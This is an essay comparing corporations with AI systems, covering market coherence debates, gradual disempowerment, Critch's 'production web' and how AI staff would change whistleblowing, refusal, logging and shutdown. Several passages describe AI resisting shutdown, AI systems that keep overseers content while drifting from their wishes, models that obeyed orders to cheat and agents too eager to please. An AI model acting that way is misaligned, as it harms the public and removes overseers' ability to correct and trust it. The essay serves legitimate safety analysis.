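Bread has tripled in price, and the two of them together want more of it, because the rise has made the bread-loving baker richer. No single shopper with consistent preferences would choose both their old and new totals. At the old prices, she could have bought 64 loaves and 48 cheeses for £112, but spent their combined £120 on 60 of each. At the new prices, both baskets cost £240, and she chooses the 64 loaves and 48 cheeses she rejected when they were cheaper.

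In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that if there are at least as many people as goods, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way compatible with people spending what they have, even if each person is perfectly consistent. Their theorem doesn't show which of these responses are common. If everyone spent an extra pound in the same way, it wouldn't matter who received it, and total demand would look like one person's. Rich and poor people spend extra money differently, so this is at best an approximation.

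### A market that nobody can exploit

Some AI researchers care about this question because they expect a capable system to end up with a utility function. The usual argument is that an outsider could otherwise exploit it, as a removal company could exploit the firm that kept moving its head office. The AI researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* that markets are a counterexample. A market has no fixed ranking of what it holds, but an outsider can't take its money through a series of trades that returns it to where it started, because every trader can refuse a trade that would leave them worse off.

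Nate Soares disagrees with Wentworth and sets out the dispute in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, using traders who exchange peppers and mushrooms. In a simpler version of the example, Alice and Bob together own 120 peppers and 120 mushrooms, and an outsider offers 40 peppers for 40 mushrooms. Alice's satisfaction score is peppers² × mushrooms, and Bob's is peppers × mushrooms². If Alice owns nearly everything, the swap raises her score from about 1.73 million to 2.05 million, so she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, it would lower his from about 1.73 million to 1.02 million, so he refuses. The goods and the offer are the same in both cases, but whether the trade happens depends on who owns the goods.

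Soares replies that the market could have preferences over who gets what, as well as over totals. Wentworth answers that the market would still miss some gains. Suppose an outsider makes two offers. The first would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. The second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, although accepting both would give them a net gain of two peppers. Soares thinks sufficiently clever traders would accept both, and Alice would then give Bob one of her extra peppers.

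Wentworth later accepted much of this. *Why Not Subagents* (2023), which he co-wrote, describes him and his co-author sharing a pizza, with each able to veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth likes anchovy least of the three, and his co-author likes it best. If they start with mushroom and can only get pepperoni by switching to anchovy first, Wentworth vetoes that switch, so they stay with mushroom.

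They can do better by signing a contract in advance. Wentworth gives up his veto over moving from mushroom to anchovy with one probability, and his co-author gives up his veto over moving from anchovy to pepperoni with another. If they set the probabilities so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before, the contract's only effect is to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both prefer. After enough contracts like this, the pair would choose as one agent with a utility function would. The argument leaves open what happens when the two disagree about which offers are likely to come.

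In the comments, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that traders don't need to fill every gap in their preferences. They could consider whole sequences of trades and avoid any that would leave everyone worse off than another available sequence. Traders who can see the sequence then lose nothing, and those who can't see it don't know what they could have gained, so neither has a reason to change. Wentworth replies that traders can plan ahead without knowing exactly which offers will come.

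Traders in real markets make many contracts, but most traders are strangers who can't bind one another to share gains across thousands of future trades. Wentworth's original description therefore fits existing markets better than Soares's, which fits a market where traders can easily make such agreements. Even in that market, the traders' bargain would determine the goal, which might not be endless growth.

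### Where companies are cleverer than people

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky asks how a company differs from a superintelligent machine. He argues that companies far outperform individuals at work that many people can do at the same time. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010 would have chosen its best player, played little above that person's level, and lost to the world champion. Similarly, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team drawn from the whole world.

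Yudkowsky thinks business strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often seem worse than their chief executive. He points out that a company's share price often falls after it does something stupid, which suggests that outsiders could see the mistake. This evidence is weak, because prices also rise after good decisions and investors may be reacting to news the company didn't have when it decided. He also notes that very few companies run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers.

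He finds little sign of a single goal either. An executive may turn down a profitable plan because she fears prosecution. Employees who murdered a rival's chief executive might benefit the company, but they would go to prison themselves. Companies sometimes act as if they wanted to survive and sometimes as if their managers were lazy, and their staff won't go to any length to save them. Rival companies, governments, trading partners and public opinion also restrain companies.

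His list of possible differences from a paperclip maximizer runs as follows.

| | A company | A paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own thinking | Can't redesign its employees' brains | Can rewrite its own algorithms |
| Speed | Thinks at human speed | Might act before people can react |
| Problems that need one mind | Adds people, who must explain things to each other | Runs one larger mind |
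| Growth | Hires people with interests of their own | Makes copies that cooperate perfectly |
| Rivals | Many of similar strength | Might turn a two-month lead into a huge one |
| Weak starting position | Has to bargain | Might invent its way out, or manipulate people |
| Tactics | Those that people can think of | Some that no human has imagined |
| Motive | Mixed | Would kill everyone to make more paperclips |

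Every row except the last is about ability. A company that cared only about profit would therefore still be much less dangerous than the machine Yudkowsky imagines. He concludes, as Alexander did, that the comparison can't show that superintelligences would be harmless or that corporations are the real danger.

AISafety.info, an introductory AI safety website, makes a similar point using Nick Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence: collective, speed and quality. Companies come closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves the term for systems far beyond existing groups. A company can sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but no number of people could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity. A commenter disputes the limit on quality and sees no reason why ordinary minds, organized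 cleverly enough, couldn't match a greater one.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, tries to measure how much adding people improves a company's ideas. If people's ideas have an average quality of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the company always picks the best one, that idea averages about 111 with two people, 150 with a hundred and 165 with a thousand. Miles's own simulation gives lower figures, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, which would fit a narrower spread. Going from a hundred people to a thousand costs ten times as much but raises the first set of figures by only about 15 points. Real colleagues also think alike, which reduces the gain further.

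Miles adds that a company can use a brilliant idea only if its managers recognize it. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts thought was a mistake, but it helped the program win. A committee of human players would probably have rejected it. This limit is weaker where a company can test ideas easily. For example, an online shop can adopt a strange page design because it sells more, even if nobody understands why. The limit is stronger for decisions such as a merger, which a company can't test repeatedly.

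Companies also react slowly. They can do a huge amount of work in a year, but a single decision has to pass from one person to the next. Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of why governments can control them.

### Harm without a single goal

A system can do steady harm even if it has no fixed ranking of most outcomes. Suppose every tin of paint a factory sells makes the buyer and the factory's owner each £5 better off and does £20 of damage to a fishery downstream. After 1,000 sales, the buyers and the owner have gained £10,000 in total, and the fishermen have lost £20,000. This market might not consistently rank most outcomes, but every sale goes through because the buyer and the owner agree to it and the fishermen can't refuse it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has a related worry about production processes that would keep running no matter who carried out each step.

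Whether there is a single goal matters more when somebody tries to stop the harm. If the government charges the factory £20 for each tin, the sale is no longer profitable, and the buyer and owner may give it up. A machine whose only goal was to sell paint would look for a way around the charge.

Companies also look for ways around such charges when the people who run them agree it is worth the effort. Yudkowsky grants that tobacco companies have at times behaved psychopathically towards the outside world. In 2006, an American federal judge found that the largest of them had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. Their managers didn't need to agree about everything to do this, since they all stood to lose if people stopped buying cigarettes.

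## What restrains companies staffed by people, and what AI staff would change

Merrell Williams, a paralegal, did much to expose the tobacco companies' deception. He sorted documents for a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and secretly copied thousands of pages. In 1994 about 4,000 pages reached a professor in California, whose university later put them online. Williams's job was as limited as the payroll clerk's, and nobody had asked him to judge the company. But people bring values to work that aren't part of their jobs, and a company can't always stop them from acting on those values.

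### Restraints inside the company

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who revealed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal stock market regulator (7%). In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, forced out or given different duties as a result.

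Employees can also refuse to do the work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract run out and publicly promised not to build AI for weapons. But other contractors took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025. Refusal works best when a company can't easily replace its staff, and it restrains an industry only if rival companies' staff refuse too.

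Managers sometimes hold a company back because they want a quiet life. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) is a study of American states that had made hostile takeovers harder, which protected managers from being thrown out by a buyer. The protected managers paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profit fell. The drop in new plants suggests that they weren't seeking growth for its own sake. Managers' preference for a quiet life limits how hard a company pursues profit, but it doesn't always help anyone else, since an old plant that stays open may be polluting a river.

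Fear of prison works differently, because only people can be imprisoned. Suppose a crime would earn a company 50 million, with a 10% chance of a 200 million fine. The expected fine is 20 million, so a company that cared only about money would commit the crime. The manager who has to give the order might gain a bonus of 100,000 but faces a 10% chance of several years in prison, so she will probably refuse. This restraint depends on her interests differing from the company's, a difference that Jensen and Meckling counted as a cost.

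### A cap on one bank's growth

Outsiders can restrain a company even if everyone inside it wants it to grow. In February 2018, after the sales scandal, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The cap had no end date. The bank had to improve its board's oversight and its risk management, and outside reviewers had to check the work.

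The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it. Over that time, the assets of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, grew by about 70%. At the same rate, Wells Fargo's assets would have reached roughly $3.3 trillion, but they were still close to $1.95 trillion. The board and investors wanted growth, and managers' pay depended on it, but none of them could get around the regulator's limit.

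It helped that the number was easy to check, since a large bank reports its assets every quarter. The bank also couldn't move its American customers to another country. But the cap applied only to assets, so the bank could still look for more profit per dollar of assets. It sold businesses, cut staff and sought more income from fees. It earned about $20 billion in 2024, compared with about $22 billion in 2018. The cap also caused problems for other people. In 2020 the Federal Reserve had to loosen it so that the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

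### A company whose staff and clients left

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in late 2001 after hiding its debts. As federal investigators began asking questions, Andersen's staff shredded large numbers of Enron documents. The Department of Justice charged the firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002. A jury convicted it in June, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August.

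Large clients began leaving Andersen within weeks of the charge, before there was a verdict. Companies pay an auditor to sign their accounts so that investors will trust them, and Andersen's signature now made investors trust them less. Partners abroad took whole offices to rival firms, and staff who could find other jobs left too. The firm had shrunk from about 28,000 employees in the United States to a few hundred by the time the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005. The Court ruled that the judge had let the jury convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong.

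Andersen shows how much a company can depend on people who are free to leave. It had few assets, such as machines or mines, that would have kept their value without its staff. Most companies are less fragile. Gabriel Markoff found in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) that no publicly traded American company convicted between 2001 and 2010 had failed because of its conviction. Prosecutors nevertheless became more willing to settle without a conviction, partly to avoid putting thousands of innocent employees out of work. They settled with Wells Fargo in this way in 2020.

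### Companies that weaken the rules

Companies can also spend money to weaken the people who restrain them, for example by lobbying. In *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (2019), Thomas Lambert found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to begin an enforcement action against American banks that lobbied than against those that didn't.

Lambert found that the lobbying banks were riskier and performed worse than the others. That is hard to explain if they were simply giving regulators useful information about themselves, and regulators went easy on them because they were well run. He takes the result as evidence of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The comparison can't completely rule out other differences between the two groups, but it supports Stross's complaint that slow AIs capture their regulators, at least for some banks. Wells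 Fargo could also afford to lobby, yet it spent seven years under the cap.

### When institutions no longer need people

Workers, customers and taxpayers restrain companies and governments partly because these institutions need them. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that if AI removed that need, people could lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to seize power.

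1. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they run on human work and thought.
2. AI becomes able to do more and more of that work, often better and more cheaply.
3. Companies and states that keep people in these roles fall behind those that don't, so even reluctant leaders replace them.
4. The less an institution needs people, the less it loses by ignoring them. A government that pays for itself by taxing data centres doesn't have to worry about a strike.
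5. Repairs in one system shift the burden to another. If wages disappear, a state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People then depend entirely on the state, which needs them less than before and depends heavily on the companies it taxes.
6. If economy, state and culture all drift in this way, people may lose the means to reverse the change.

Even extensive delegation is not enough for the last step, permanent disempowerment, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines as the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of any realistic way to regain it. People often delegate while keeping the power to change the rules. A shareholder who has never chosen a supplier still has influence if she can vote out the directors who did.

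Oil-rich countries offer some evidence on step 4, because a government with oil revenue needs its taxpayers less. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that major oil exporters tend to be less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo tracked individual countries over a much longer period and found that growing oil revenue didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one. So a government's need for taxes is one reason it listens to people, but established institutions can outlast that need. Even an oil state still needs human soldiers, officials and police officers, though, and AI might replace them too.

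AI probably won't replace human staff all at once. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams work better, they could win even when their results fit their human members' values less well. Important work would then move away from human values while people were still doing part of it.

### Would everyone lose, or only most people?

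The blog post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that wages might vanish but denies that all humans would lose power, because some people would still own capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to these owners. If AI systems did earn something, governments could tax it. The post concludes that AI that does what its owners want would lead to extreme concentration of power, which is bad in a different way. Its writer guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than such a concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

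The writer also expects people to react. A slow process gives them time to notice it, and the heads of a few governments and companies would have strong reasons to stop something that was about to disempower them too. Near the end, though, the writer gives a stronger version of the argument the post criticizes. In this version, AI products flatter their users, the users adopt beliefs that excuse what their AI does, and the careful minority who want honest AI own a shrinking share of the economy. Each person who joins in gains an advantage over their neighbours, even though people as a whole end up worse off.

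In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out the feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, political conflict and dislike of the technology. People act on what they expect, as depositors do in a bank run, so fear of losing their jobs could start a large conflict long before AI could take those jobs. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of powerful AI.

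Andersen's clients left in something like a bank run, which destroyed the firm faster than any court could have. That supports Jedlička's point that restraint can arrive suddenly. But the clients had four other large firms to go to, and Andersen depended on their fees. A protest by people whose work and money nobody needs might be just as angry but achieve much less. Jedlička shows that a smooth decline is unlikely, but doesn't establish how the conflict would end.

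### A battery company that loses its people

In 2016, Scott Alexander imagined an economy that no longer needs people in *Ascended Economy?*, a post on Slate Star Codex. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company pursues profit, but each person involved wants something else from it. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers want to support their families, and the chief executive wants a yacht. The shareholders are saving for retirement, and the customer is a mother who wants to drive her child to football practice.

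Alexander then replaces them one at a time. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them and software runs the company. Each change raises profit. Later an automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Output can then keep rising even though hardly anyone who wants anything is left among the owners or customers.

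In the simplest version, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they could keep growing without selling to a person. Alexander doubts anyone would set this up on purpose. The first companies exist to sell to people, the next exist to sell to those companies, and human shareholders ultimately own them all. He thinks it could happen by accident if there were a hundred layers of companies and each had a slightly different goal from the one below it. If each layer kept 99% of the previous layer's purpose, about 37% of the original purpose would be left after a hundred layers.

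The two companies would also need land and electricity, and the owners of those would have little use for mining robots as payment. So the companies would have to sell to outsiders or take what they needed without paying. Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought a superintelligence would probably arrive first.

### The production web

Andrew Critch tells a more detailed story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Technology companies start selling software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that managers let it do their jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies then trade mostly with one another, because they can close deals faster than companies that have to wait for a human. Critch calls this network the "production web".

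For a long time, people get many cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the automated companies are doing harm. The companies' directors are no longer sure whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

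Critch tells the story several times with different details but the same ending. In one version companies automate their engineers before their managers, and in another the banks automate as well instead of being bypassed. He calls something like this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter who carries out the steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Different people may lead at different times, and if one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and that person catches up.

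In the story, competition keeps the process moving in the same direction because it removes slow producers, whatever made them slow. Critch concludes that fixing or switching off a single AI system would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure, for example through an agreement between companies. Wells Fargo's sales quotas worked similarly on a small scale, staying in place after the employees who gamed them were gone.

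The story assumes that companies adopt the most efficient method fairly quickly. A reviewer on the same page doubts this because big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to the change. The uniform prices of American retail chains and the slow spread of good methods between Indian textile firms support the reviewer. AI that spreads as easily as software would remove some of the delay in adopting better methods, but customers would still be angry about the change.

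### Whom a loyal AI would protect

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked Critch at what point a company whose AI really served its shareholders would use its resources in a way that hurt them. Such a company would also automate, trade with other companies and produce as much as it could. But if oxygen were running out, its AI would put a lot of effort into securing oxygen for the shareholders. Christiano therefore thinks Critch's story works only if the AI systems are badly misaligned, and that the best remedy is to make each system do what its owner wants.

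Critch answered that boards might give up control step by step. At first the AI chief executive checks with the board before important decisions, but when the board notices that rivals decide faster, it tells the AI to check less often. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but none can risk going first. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board wants is what he means by a misaligned one. The dispute is therefore partly about the word "misaligned" and partly about how much a company would lose by staying careful.

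Christiano thinks it would lose very little. Suppose one owner reinvests 99% of her income and another reinvests 95% so that he can live well, and both earn the same return. When the first fortune has grown 10,000 times, the second has grown about 6,900 times, so he is still immensely rich. If looking after people costs a few per cent of income, a company that does it falls behind its competitors very slowly. Careful checks could cost more than that if they made a company miss deals, but nobody has measured how much.

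But loyalty to shareholders leaves out harm to everyone else. Suppose 100 companies each have a different 1% of the population as shareholders, and each company's AI is perfectly loyal to them. Each company could adopt a new process that would earn it 10 million and do 50 million of damage, spread evenly over the population. Its own shareholders would bear only 1% of that damage, or 0.5 million, so its AI adopts the process. Once all 100 companies have done so, each group of shareholders has gained 10 million and lost 50 million, even though every AI did what its owners wanted.

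Christiano answers that loyal AI systems would see this coming, warn their owners and help them reach an agreement. That is plausible when a handful of governments or very large companies face a disaster that would kill their own leaders, but less so when the damage is slow and falls mostly on other people.

His objection doesn't cover people who own nothing. The poorer half of American households own only about 1% of the country's shares. Suppose wages have vanished and a person needs £20,000 a year to live. At a return of 5%, she needs £400,000 of capital. If she has only £100,000, it will last about six years. In a fast-growing economy with a return of 25%, £80,000 would support her indefinitely, as long as prices for food and land didn't rise. Faster growth lowers the amount a person needs to own, but people with no capital would still have no investment income.

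People without capital would need a share from the state or from charity. Alexander hoped that governments might give every citizen a few shares in the automated economy. These would give people the protection Christiano describes, provided they could not sell the shares in a bad year. The best time to ask for them is while governments still need workers. Otherwise the poor would depend on the goodwill of a state that no longer needs them, a weakness Kulveit and colleagues describe in their fifth step.

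### AI staff and human staff compared

Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude models run a small shop in Anthropic's offices. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes what happened after they added an AI chief executive to keep the AI shopkeeper profitable. The shopkeeper often asked if it could treat customers leniently, and the chief executive agreed about eight times as often as it refused. This eagerness to please limited the shop's profits. When an employee offered to fix a price now for onions to be delivered in January, the agents were keen, and another employee had to point out that the United States had banned trading in onion futures in 1958. The stakes were tiny and newer models have replaced these ones, so the trial is a poor guide to how a large company would behave.

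The table sets out what would change if AI agents did most of a company's work.

| | Human staff | AI staff | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Replacing a skilled person takes months | A new copy starts at once | Weaker, since losing staff costs little |
| Speed | Large decisions take weeks | Decisions can take seconds | Weaker, unless checks are as fast |
| Shared training | Many people who judge differently | One way of judging, repeated | Stronger or weaker, depending on the model |
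| Private interests | Want pay and an easy life, fear prison | No salary or sentence to worry about | Weaker against crimes ordered from above, stronger against theft and idleness |
| Refusal | Depends on the person | Developers can train it in | Stronger, if the employer can't remove it |
| Records | Much of the talk leaves no trace | Software can log every message | Stronger, if somebody else holds the logs |
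| Shutdown | People lose jobs and fight back | An operator can stop an agent | Stronger at first, weaker once people depend on it |

Because AI staff can be copied, a company that owns its computers and has a licence for a model can't lose its staff to a rival, which is what destroyed Andersen. Only its customers and suppliers can stop doing business with it. But the model's supplier could withdraw the licence, which gives one outsider more power over the company than any group of employees has today.

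Shared training matters most for leaks. Suppose 50 employees know about a fraud and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If 50 copies of one model all reach the same decision, the chance is still 2%. A developer could also train the model to report serious fraud nearly every time, which no employer could expect of people. But a model that wrongly identifies fraud in an honest company would make the same mistake in every office that used it.

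AI staff would not fear prison, but the people who direct them still would, though they might find it easier to avoid blame. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction because the jury could convict without finding that anyone knew the shredding was wrong. If a manager only asks for higher profit and the software deletes the files on its own, prosecutors may struggle to find anyone who knew the deletion was wrong. Courts could respond by holding the company responsible for whatever its AI agents do, as they often do with employees.

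Experiments suggest that people do use this distance. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16% were honest when they could set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. In other experiments, the researchers gave human agents and language models written orders to cheat. The models usually obeyed, while the humans were much more likely to refuse. The most effective remedy was a line in the user's instructions forbidding cheating on that particular task, which a boss who wants cheating won't include.

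The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and Shen and colleagues found that newer Claude models were more careful. Trained refusals have a great advantage over human ones because an agent doesn't depend on a wage and can't be threatened with dismissal. But they restrain a company only if it can't get around them. It might switch to a more obedient model, retrain one whose weights it can download, or leave the refusing agents out of the conversation, as the AI consultancies did. A law that required every supplier to train in the same refusals would prevent the first of these. Human conscience, by contrast, varies so much that no employer can be sure of hiring only people who will do anything they're told.

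Complete logs could have exposed the shredding at Andersen in an afternoon, but logs from AI staff would be hard to read in full. A thousand agents that each write 10,000 words a day produce 10 million words. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so checking everything would take more than 80 full-time readers. Another AI model could check the logs much faster, but it might miss whatever the agents missed if the same developer had trained both. The company also mustn't be able to edit the logs, which suggests sending them to an auditor or regulator as the agents write them.

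The clearest advantage of AI staff seems to be that they are easier to shut down. A regulator who closes a bank branch puts people out of work, but stopping an agent requires no severance pay. The advantage shrinks as people depend more on the agents. Christiano described an extreme case on the podcast AXRP (2021), in which people delegate their work to 100 billion AI "employees". In that scenario, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to switch them off. Most of the actors in the world would be AI systems that didn't want to go back. When Andersen closed, its clients had new auditors within months because the people who knew how to audit had moved to other firms. A country that had let such skills die out would have to leave the agents running or go without services such as audits or electricity.
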